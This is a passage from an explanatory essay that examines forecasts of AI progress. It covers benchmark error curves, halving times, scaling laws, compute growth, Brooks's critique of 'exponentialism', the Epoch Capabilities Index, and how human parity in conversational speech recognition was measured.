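He warned that real human perplexity might be much higher. The upper bound converts in the same way to a perplexity of 142, and *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) reports later estimates of about 1.3 bits, and higher for some texts. The comparison is rough because the texts differ. But if the upper figure is closer to the truth, the language models of early 2016 already predicted words better than people did, even though they still made factual errors such as placing Hever Castle on Long Beach.

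For images, Shakirov assumed that combining networks would reduce the error by the same ratio as before. The single residual network of 2015 had a top-5 error of 6.7% on one view of each picture, and a combination of such networks with another design had reached 3.08%. A newer single network had an error of 5.3%, so a similar combination should reach about 2.4%. He added that about 0.3% of the ImageNet labels were wrong and that another new training technique should bring further gains, so the "real error" would soon fall below 2%. This forecast went only a modest step beyond existing results. It also allowed for the error floor, although subtracting the whole 0.3% assumes that the network was marked wrong on every mislabelled picture.

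For speech, Shakirov expected that machines might overtake people in 2016. He had two machine scores for each test set, from 2014 and 2015. If the errors fell by the same factor once more, they would be 7.0% in real noise, 9.9% on European accents and 8.1% on the harder audiobooks, all below the paid transcribers' error rates. A straight line through the same points gives even lower errors, including a negative one for noise. Two points are too few to tell which kind of curve the errors follow. He also cited Google's report that its word error rate had dropped from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015, a halving time of about 16 months.

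### From test scores to the cortex

Even if all of these forecasts came true, they would not amount to human-level AI. To make the case for human-level AI, Shakirov divided the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, by function and argued that neural networks already worked at about human level for 70% of it. The table lists the share of the cortex he assigned to each function beside the results his review gives for that function.

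| Share of cortex | Function, according to Shakirov | Machine results in his review |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Low-level vision | Better than people at finding the boundaries of objects |
| 15% | Recognising images and actions | ImageNet error below the human score; 73.1% on sports videos, with no human score |
| 15% | Detecting and tracking objects | 76.4% on a detection benchmark, with no human score |
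| 15% | Recognising and pronouncing speech | Better than paid transcribers on one of four test sets |
| 10% | Reinforcement learning (learning from reward) | Go and Atari video games |
| 10% | Low-level movement | Robotic hands "not very dexterous" |
| 20% | Complex reasoning, tool use and language | First attempts, such as the chatbot trained on film subtitles |

The scores in the last column are measurements, but the shares are rough, as Shakirov acknowledged, and it is an assumption that a program's score shows how much of a brain region's work it can do. The visual areas of the cortex also let a person judge distances, catch a ball and notice that a cup is about to fall off a table. A network that chooses among 1,000 labels for a still photograph does none of this, so it can beat a person at labelling without being able to do the work of those areas. Shakirov had no human score for object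 detection. He also described AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a champion at Go, as powerful only in its own "very simple world".

He made a similar conversion elsewhere in the review, using the scores of three networks that answered questions about pictures to calculate the age of a person with equivalent ability. The ages were 4.45 years in May 2015, 5.45 in November and 6.2 the following March. On this scale, the networks improved about twice as fast as children do. However, the scale covers only answers to questions about pictures, and six-year-olds have many other abilities.

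For the remaining 30%, Shakirov argued that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, so reasoning should not be much harder for networks than vision. He set movement aside because people born without fingers still develop normal intelligence. Less than three years had passed between AlexNet's victory and the first networks to beat the human score on ImageNet, so he expected human-level reasoning less than three years after the subtitle chatbot beat CleverBot. The chatbot paper dates from June 2015, so his estimate implies human-level reasoning by mid-2018.

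The similarity of the tissue suggests that one kind of learning might serve for both vision and reasoning, but not how long engineers would need to develop it. On ImageNet, the gap between machines and people could at least be measured in hindsight, since AlexNet's error in 2012 was about three times the human score that Karpathy set in 2014. The chatbot had beaten another chatbot in a test without human answers, so nobody knew how far it was from matching people. Shakirov could reply that far more people were now working on the problem. He estimated that half a billion dollars would buy 64,000 graphics processors, and that another half a billion would pay for training 2,000 researchers to use them. He also complained that the sceptics relied on authority instead of analysing the trends, and he asked for a paper like his that reached the opposite conclusion.

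### What Hinton and Ng expected

Shakirov presented Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of AlexNet, as the source of a moderate forecast, but Hinton had declined to give one. When an interviewer asked him in March 2016 for a timeline to human-level abilities, he answered "More than five years" and refused to go further, according to the Maclean's article *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*. He did not think anyone could see much beyond five years. The speed of DeepMind's success at Go had just surprised him, so he was cautious about predicting slow progress as well as fast progress.

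In the same interview, Hinton described with pleasure how fast the image error had fallen, but he judged how far machines were from human-level ability by the size of the networks. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons, and the largest networks then had about a billion connections. He believed human-level ability would require about as many as the brain has, a millionfold increase. That is about 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at one a year or 40 years at one every two years, though Hinton gave no dates. His estimate also assumed that ability depends mainly on size.

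Andrew Ng, who led the laboratory that built Deep Speech, was the sceptic in Shakirov's review. His remark about "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", in Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, referred to AI that turns evil. When asked about sentient AI in 40 years, he gave no date and said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". As evidence, he said that translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

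Shakirov used translation to make the opposite point, citing a network that scored 40.06 on a Chinese-to-English test where human translators scored 35.76. These are BLEU scores, which count the short word sequences that a translation shares with reference translations and so give lower scores to good translations that use other words. The network's developers had also trained it to raise its BLEU score, which was 33.2 before that training. The result is therefore compatible with Ng's observation that people translated better.

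Ng also expected large effects well before human-level AI. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and that he forecast that advanced robotics would take people's jobs. He clearly applied the long horizon to general intelligence only later, when he told Stanford News (2019) that it "might be hundreds of years or thousands of years" away and that nobody saw a clear way to get there.

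### How parity became a line on a chart

In 2017 two projects began gathering data to replace such impressions. In June the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, began a public collection of benchmark results. Eckersley wrote in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* that the aim was to find the ratio of hype to real progress. EFF also wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon raise legal and political questions. The collection drew on earlier ones, including Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI*, which examined the shape of the performance curves.

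Eckersley and Nasser plotted the best score on each task over time. They marked some tasks as ones most capable people can do and others as ones only the best experts or organisations can do, but they called human performance "a very arbitrary standard". They also listed many tasks as unsolved. They described writing computer programs from a description in ordinary language as "very unsolved", along with a task they had added themselves, which was to build a single system that could solve all the solved problems in the collection.

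The AI Index (2017), a Stanford-led annual survey of the field, followed in November. It covered publications, start-ups and job openings as well as scores for vision, language and speech. One chapter was titled "Towards Human-Level Performance?" and the next "What's Missing?". Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist on its steering committee, told MIT Technology Review (2017) that there had been real breakthroughs but artificial general intelligence was still a long way off.

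A chart of this kind usually has a curve for machines and a horizontal line for people, and the point where they cross looks like a datable event. Newspapers and websites reported the crossing without saying who the people were. According to BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017), which cited the Index, machines surpassed people at "image detection" in 2014. A Wired article, reposted by Strategic Study India (2017), printed the EFF's ImageNet chart with a caption that dated the crossing to 2016, although it occurred in 2015 according to the published results.

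Retellings also changed the tasks. The copy of the Bloomberg article on SupplyChainBrain illustrates the fall in ImageNet errors, from 28.5% to less than 2.5%, with the label "this is a dog with a tennis ball". Contest entrants never had to produce a sentence about how two objects relate. The same article reported that machines had matched people on telephone speech.

Readers of these charts drew different conclusions. Bloomberg's headline was sceptical. Mother Jones (2017) reprinted some of the Index's charts, commented that existing systems did not deserve the name AI, and guessed that progress would accelerate quickly in around ten years. Tech Monitor described a battle between humans and machines in which robots "easily outperform regular employees in certain visual tasks" but had not yet won at language.

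Two years later, AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) repeated the Index's list of human-level milestones, but warned that such results do not show how well a system performs other tasks. According to a footnote to its ImageNet chart, the human score came from "a single person annotating images" and did not represent people in general. That person, a Stanford doctoral student, was the only one behind the ImageNet comparison with "regular employees".

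## Whether the error curves were exponential

Howard and Shakirov each based their arguments on a few scores. In 2017 the mathematician Sarah Constantin gathered longer series for chess, Go, video games, images, speech, translation and language tests, and examined the shape of each curve. ImageNet accuracy had jumped in 2012 and then flattened, so she at first thought it plausible that the curve was S-shaped and that deep learning was nearing its limit, perhaps at about human level.

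Constantin later wrote in a correction at the top of her post that the flattening was not evidence of a slowdown, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. When she plotted the negative logarithm of the error instead, ImageNet performance rose in a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012. A straight line on this plot means that errors fell exponentially. In a second post, she plotted six more image benchmarks the same way. Nearly all rose, and some were clearly straight.

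The possible exception was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The best error there was 0.7% to 0.8% in 1998, about 0.4% five years later and 0.21% after almost twenty years. The error took five years to halve the first time and about fifteen the second. The test set has 10,000 digits, so the best program was by then misreading 21 of them, and reading one more correctly would have cut the error by about 5%.

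Constantin saw the same pattern in chess and Go programs, whose Elo ratings had gone up by roughly equal amounts each year. An Elo rating measures playing strength, and it is also a logarithm:

odds of A beating B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B)/400)

Every 400 Elo points multiply a program's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore multiplies those odds by about 1.33 each year, so its progress is exponential when measured in odds but linear when measured in points.

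Her correction applied only to images. In speech, older recognisers had levelled off at error rates well over 10% on telephone conversations, and she found that deep networks broke this plateau around 2011. Scores on language tests had risen steadily for years with no visible boost from deep learning, and translation scores showed no clear trend. She expected more of the same method to bring steady improvement "at least for a while", and saw no reason for the curves to bend upward.

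She also described the returns to computing power as roughly constant, which is true only per doubling. If doubling from one thousand processors to two thousand removes a certain share of the errors, removing the same share again takes two thousand more.

### Halving times for ImageNet and for Google's speech recogniser

Constantin judged her lines by eye, but the contest results are enough to calculate a slope. The winning top-5 error fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, which gives a halving time of

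h = 4 years / log₂(25.8 / 3.57) = 4 / 2.85 ≈ 1.4 years

A line fitted to the logarithms of all five winning errors has the same halving time and accounts for 99% of their variation. A straight line fitted to the raw errors accounts for 96% of their variation, even though it predicts an error below zero in 2016. Many kinds of curve fit five falling numbers closely, so only later results can distinguish between them.

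Extending the exponential for two more years gives a top-5 error of 1.3% in 2017. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) describes the actual winner, which had an error of 2.25%. That was 37% lower than the winning error two years earlier, but 70% higher than the extrapolated value.

| Period | Winning top-5 error | Halving time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 28.2% to 25.8% | 7.8 years |
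| 2011–2012 | 25.8% to 16.4% | 1.5 years |
| 2012–2013 | 16.4% to 11.7% | 2.1 years |
| 2013–2014 | 11.7% to 6.7% | 1.2 years |
| 2014–2015 | 6.7% to 3.57% | 1.1 years |
| 2015–2017 | 3.57% to 2.25% | 3.0 years |

Most winners averaged several networks, so part of any year's gain could have come from averaging more of them. Comparing single networks, each tested on one view of each picture, avoids this problem. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* lists a top-5 error of 6.7% for the 152-layer residual network of late 2015 and 4.47% for the strongest new network of 2017. The halving time is again about three years, so averaging doesn't explain the slowdown.

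The cause of the slowdown is harder to establish. Progress may have stayed exponential with a longer halving time, or the error may have been approaching a floor. If 1.8% of the pictures were impossible to get right and the rest of the error halved every 13 months, the error in 2017 would have been 2.3%, which also fits. One more contest result is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Extended to 2025, the original exponential gives an implausibly low error of 0.025%, or 25 of the contest's 100,000 test photographs. Shakirov had cited an estimate that about 0.3% of the photographs, or 300, were mislabelled. The exponential falls below that level in 2020, after which a system could have matched it only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

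For speech, Google's reported word error rate fell from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015, halving about every 16 months. At that pace it would be 2.8% in 2017 and 0.04% in 2025. The 2025 figure is four wrong words in 10,000, fewer than two careful transcribers would disagree on. But Google chose the recordings, and Shakirov repeated the two percentages without identifying the test set or giving a human baseline. A company can also lower its error rate by collecting more of the kind of speech it tests on.

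Progress in those years was slower on a public test, the Switchboard telephone calls. Baidu's first Deep Speech paper, from 2014, lists a best error rate of 10.4%, and Constantin gives 6.3% for Microsoft's 2016 system. At that pace the error halves every 2.8 years, about half as fast as Google's rate. Both rates fairly describe progress in speech recognition, so a forecaster could have picked either one and claimed to be following the data.

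### Power laws and what they cost

The halving times describe what happened without explaining it. The best explanation available is the power law. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, tested it on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained six kinds of network on training sets of increasing size and measured the error ε on new examples. In all four fields it followed

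ε(m) ≈ α × m^(−β)

where m is the number of training examples and α and β are constants. The relation held across many network designs and training methods, but the constants differed between fields, and the team could find them only by experiment.

The exponent β determines how much more data a developer needs to halve the error. The multiple is 2^(1/β), which is 4 for β = 0.5, 10 for 0.3 and 1,024 for 0.1. Baidu found that ten times the speech data removes about 40% of the errors. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.22, so halving the errors takes about 23 times the data.

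*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used such curves to estimate how much more data models would need to reach target error rates. Speech recognition would need 33 times as much, and language models that predict one character at a time would need 971 times as much, because language has the smallest exponents. If the available data doubled every year, speech recognition would reach its target in five years and the character models in ten.

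Error depends on the size of the network as well as the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) fitted it as a joint function of both for a range of image and language tasks. When the network's size was fixed, error followed a power law in the amount of data within a certain range, and when the data was fixed, it did the same for size. Outside these ranges the curve flattens. A small network eventually stops benefiting from more text, and a huge one trained on a few books has too little to learn from.

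The best-known versions of these laws describe language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported that the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell as a power law in the amount of computing, with an exponent of about 0.05. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of training text. As computing increased, the loss was lowest when network size and the amount of text grew in equal proportion. Hoffmann's team also added a constant to the formula to represent the part of the loss that no model can remove.

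The reducible loss is the part above that constant. If it falls as a power of the computing power C, and C grows by a factor g each year, then

reducible loss after t years = starting value × g^(−βt)

halving time = ln 2 / (β × ln g)

This decline is exponential, but it can be very slow. Our World in Data, a research publication that draws on a database kept by Epoch AI, estimates that the computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. With an exponent of 0.05, each year's growth multiplies the reducible loss by 4.3^(−0.05) = 0.93, so that loss falls by 7% a year and takes nine and a half years to halve.

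Suppose a model has a perplexity of 30 and the best possible model would have 12. After one year of such progress the perplexity is 28, and after ten years it is 19. By then, the computing power has grown by a factor of more than two million.

### Better methods and more machines

Better methods also reduce the error. The 2015 residual network made fewer mistakes on ImageNet than Oxford's 2014 network and needed less computation, so its design accounts for much of the gain.

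Researchers measure this kind of progress by the computation needed to match an old result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Combined with 4.3-fold annual growth in computing, an eight-month halving is equivalent to 12-fold annual growth. The reducible loss in the example then falls by 12% a year instead of 7%, and halves in five and a half years.

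Prices reflect the combined effect of better methods and cheaper hardware. Stewart (2026) reports in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

Progress stays exponential only as long as the inputs keep multiplying, and so far they have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, because each year companies installed 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. In 2019 a system with more than 10,000 chips was rare, and by 2024 xAI had one with 200,000. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI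 computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

There are signs that new AI computing capacity is growing more slowly. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. They add that growth may have slowed further since 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

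If the computation used for training also slowed to 2.5-fold growth a year, the halving time in the example without better methods would rise from nine and a half years to fifteen. Nobody can yet say whether that is happening. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts every stage of a model's training and, where a developer publishes no total, uses estimates based on the hardware and how it was used. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026.

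### Brooks's iPod and the decade after it

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and a founder of iRobot, thought people trusted such curves far too much. He called this habit "exponentialism" in his September 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. MIT Technology Review published a shorter version a month later.

His main example was a series of figures he had used to impress sponsors of his laboratory. An iPod costing $400 or less offered 10 gigabytes of music storage in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. He wrote that extrapolating the series to 2017 gives 160,000 gigabytes. The top iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost much more than $400.

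Brooks's extrapolation assumes one doubling a year, but his figures double only four times in five years. At that pace the 2017 device would have had about 41,000 gigabytes, still 160 times its actual capacity. The series stopped because 160 gigabytes would hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, and nobody would pay for more. Brooks concluded that an exponential can collapse when it reaches a physical limit or when there is no longer an economic reason to continue it.

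He thought Moore's law had lasted so long because digital circuits only have to detect whether a charge is present. They can still do this reliably as their parts shrink, until the parts hold so few electrons that quantum effects interfere. Even so, the doubling time had lengthened from one year to more than two. He saw no such mechanism behind deep learning, whose success he called "30 years in the making" and "an isolated event". Other ideas from neglected areas of research might bring similar jumps, but no law determines how often they occur.

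He was right about the error curves until two months before he wrote, when an ImageNet result broke the 1.4-year halving time. The iPod is also a good model for a benchmark near its limit. Once most of the remaining errors involve disputes about labels, a research team gains little by removing another tenth of a point and moves to a harder test.

Brooks's second condition, an economic reason to continue, has held for computing power. Buyers of music players had enough storage in 2007, but buyers of AI have so far kept finding uses for better models. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year. Brooks's argument still applies to future growth, since spending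 cannot grow fourfold a year for long before it exceeds what any company can raise.

Brooks's claim that deep learning was an isolated event has held up worst. Three months after his essay, Hestness and colleagues published power laws that gave developers a reason to expect regular returns from the same method at larger scale. Brooks was right that no law predicts when a new method will arrive. But he expected a wait after the jump from deep learning, and instead there were years of fairly steady improvement.

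Other sceptics argued that progress was linear. The International Institute for Analytics' *AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology* argued that AI research had been going on for over 60 years and would already have conquered the world if it were exponential. That does not follow, because something that grows by 5% a year is growing exponentially, yet after 60 years it is only 19 times its original size. The article's practical reasons for slow adoption are stronger, including that ordinary companies are short of training data and that AI takes over single tasks rather than whole jobs. But it did not specify what was growing linearly, and Howard had left the same gap in 2014.

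### A scale that outlasts its tests

A single benchmark covers only a few years of progress before it saturates. To follow language models for longer, Epoch AI links many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If some models took both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the hard test is. Epoch can then place a model that took only the hard test on the same scale.

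Epoch AI spells out the formula for a sister index built from mathematics questions. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Put differently, the odds of a correct answer are e^(a(θ − b)), so a fixed gain in ability always multiplies the odds by the same factor. This is the relation between Elo points and the odds of winning, with a question in place of the opponent.

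In a hypothetical example, a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, and each rise multiplies its odds of success on a certain test by four.

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 256 to 9 | 97% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% | 0.9% |

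The score follows an S-curve, and in the last years the error falls almost exactly fourfold a year. Steadily rising ability, S-shaped accuracy and exponentially falling error can therefore all describe the same progress. On a real test, the error would eventually reach a floor and stop falling, so the results in the last rows of the table would not occur.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, to the summer of 2026. For models without the ability to work through a problem in writing before answering, the rate had been 6 points a year. The points have no natural unit. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Fourteen points are therefore seven tenths of the difference between those two models.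 Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 is not 15% better than 130. Because both reference points are machines, a score alone doesn't show how a model compares with people.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the rise was faster than linear, more carefully than anyone had tested the curves of the 2010s. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted scores up to six months later. For three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, a shallow one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, with a jump between them of about five points on the index. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate after 2024 remains uncertain.

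This is close to the sudden lift in performance from a new idea that Brooks had allowed for, except that the trend also became steeper. The acceleration may be narrow, because the three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on the results. The fourth measure is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted its results best.

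The models of November 2026 were ahead of the steeper line. Extended to mid-November, that line gives a score of 168, and Epoch AI put the 90% range for a new leading model at about 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Fable's score was at the upper edge of the range and about five months ahead of the line. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI systems now contribute to AI research and could be speeding it up, which was Howard's second reason for expecting no plateau, but they also note that Fable's score is a single data point.

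Epoch also revises its scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Epoch's earlier score for GPT-6 Astra as 166, three points below the later one. Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, and in November it also changed its statistical method, which shifted the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. A six-point lead over the trend is larger than these revisions, but not by much.

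One number also hides differences between subjects. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models ordinary office tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led the index that month, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

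## Speech recognition after the parity claim of 2016

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. The usual figure for human performance on such calls, a word error rate of 4%, came from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997). The paper compared the best machine score Lippmann could find with the best human score on each of six sets of recordings.

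| Recordings | People | Best machine | Machine errors per human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Questions to a naval database, read aloud | 0.1% | 3.6% | over 30 |
| Newspaper sentences with loud car noise | about 1% | 12.8% | 13 |
| Business news, good microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% | 16 |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |
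| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 4% | 43% | 11 |

The cheap microphone raised the listeners' error rate by less than half a percentage point and the recogniser's by more than 17. Spontaneous speech was also much harder for machines than read speech. In an experiment that Lippmann describes, people held a conversation and later read out a transcript of it. The recogniser had an error rate of 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading.

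People still outperformed machines when neither could use context to guess words. Listeners got 2% of the words wrong in nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive". A recogniser without its rules about likely word pairs had an error rate of 17% on a vocabulary of similar size. Those rules had compensated for its poor recognition of speech sounds.

Some of Lippmann's scores overstate human accuracy. On the business news, individual listeners had an average error rate of 1.9%, and the lower rates in the table come from a majority vote among three listeners. The 4% for telephone calls is even less well supported. It is the error rate of the court reporters and temporary staff who first transcribed the calls, and Lippmann's source was a personal communication that later researchers could not trace.

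### Microsoft's transcribers and IBM's

Microsoft's team therefore measured human performance again in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). They used a test set that the US standards institute NIST had assembled in 2000. It has two parts of about 21,000 words each. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while in the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

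The Microsoft team wanted to measure the error rate of professional transcribers during ordinary work. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, so the team added the test calls to one week's batch without saying so. One transcriber typed each clip from scratch, and another listened again and corrected the transcript. Both heard the same short clips as the machine, with only one side of the conversation at a time.

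The machine combined many networks trained on 2,000 hours of calls. Some were convolutional networks adapted from image recognition, and others were LSTMs that processed the sound both forwards and backwards. Language models then rescored the 500 most probable transcripts of each clip. Adding recurrent language models to a model based on word counts lowered perplexity from 69 to about 50 and, with one of the acoustic networks, cut the error rate from 8.6% to 6.8%. The best single network had an error rate of 6.4% on Switchboard, and only the combination, at 5.8%, reached the transcribers' level.

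IBM's researchers thought the human error rate looked high compared with Lippmann's 4%. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), they had Appen, IBM's usual supplier, transcribe the same calls. Appen chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each worked alone, listened to everything three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on every minute of speech. A senior colleague then checked all three transcripts.

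| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Appen transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Appen transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Appen transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

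IBM used the best of the three checked transcripts as the human baseline, with error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had lower error rates than Microsoft's, but higher ones than the human baseline on both parts. Saon and colleagues concluded that human parity was within reach on Switchboard and "a distant dream" on CallHome.

Choosing the best of the three transcribers after scoring them all favours the humans, but it explains little of the difference on CallHome. Even before any checking, Appen's weakest transcriber made far fewer errors there than Microsoft's supplier. A likelier cause is the context available to Appen's staff, who could hear the entire conversation. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), by two members of the Microsoft team, reports this detail, which came from IBM. Hearing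 the entire conversation helps most when the speakers are relatives, who mention people and events without explaining them.

The transcribers' care also mattered. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while Appen's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues suspected that professionals under pressure to transcribe a lot tend to skip what they are unsure of.

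Microsoft's claim therefore holds against routine commercial transcription without context, where the two scores were statistically tied. On Switchboard the machine led by about 20 words. The claim fails against careful transcribers who hear both sides of the call, and by a wide margin on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo pointed out that the human score could improve if more people worked on each call or discussed their disagreements, so any parity claim depends on how much human effort is counted.

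Later in 2017, Microsoft reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, the same as Appen's best transcriber. Xiong, Wu and colleagues described the new version in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. This version added another type of acoustic network and a language model that used earlier turns in the conversation, giving it some of the context that had helped Appen's staff.

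### Familiar voices and similar mistakes

Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. Networks are good at memorising how a particular person talks, so the test may have overstated how well the systems would do with new speakers. CallHome was fairer in this respect, and on it the systems were much further behind Appen's transcribers.

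Stolcke and Droppo checked whether Microsoft's 2016 system benefited from having heard test speakers in training. Its error rate averaged 5.9% on the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% on the other four. The human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, averaged 6.0% and 7.7% on the same two groups, so the four new speakers were harder to understand. This is good evidence against a large benefit from familiarity, although four speakers are too few to rule out a small one.

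The machine and the transcribers also tended to have trouble with the same speakers. The correlation between their error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both mostly got short words wrong, and on Switchboard each wrote "is" for "was" nine times.

Notably, the machine confused "uh", which speakers use to hold their turn, with "uh-huh", which listeners use to encourage the other person to go on, far more often than people did. It made this mistake 29 times on Switchboard, compared with four times for people. The two sound similar, and the system had no model of whose turn it was. The confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

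At a speech technology conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo asked visitors to guess which of two faulty transcripts came from a person. The visitors saw the correct text beside both versions but could not hear the recording. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly different from chance. Most of them had some background in speech processing, so human and machine errors were hard to tell apart in writing.

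### Mistakes in the reference transcripts

By 2021 IBM had lowered the record error rate on Switchboard to 4.3%. Its researchers acknowledged that most of the test speakers appear in the training data and that developers tune their systems on the test set. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020) tested commercial recognisers on fresh recordings of real conversations and found error rates well above the published records.

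For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to listen to the benchmark's calls again and correct the reference transcripts. Most corrections involved contractions. A conversion program had turned every "I'm" into "I am", so the scoring software could count one misheard contraction as two errors. The team also stopped counting "uh-huh" and similar sounds, because one commercial system leaves them out on purpose.

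After changes to the reference transcripts and the scoring rules, the measured error rate of IBM's system fell from 4.6% to 2.3%. Half of its apparent errors had come from those transcripts and rules.

Faria and colleagues scored paid human services by the same rules. The two best, which charged $1.25 and $2.75 a minute, had error rates of 4.8% and 4.3%. Two others left out so many words that their error rates were 13.0% and 11.7%. Mansfield and colleagues had found in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (2021) that people miss words more often than they misrecognise them. Microsoft's commercial recogniser, which cost about three cents a minute, had an error rate of 4.5%, between those of the two best human services.

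The comparison was slightly uneven. IBM's system received clips already cut at the right places, while the human services received whole calls. But when correcting the references, the linguist could consult the human transcripts and not the machine ones, which if anything helped the humans. These differences are probably too small to explain IBM's two-point lead. Nobody has rescored Appen's transcripts, the best human ones, under the new rules.

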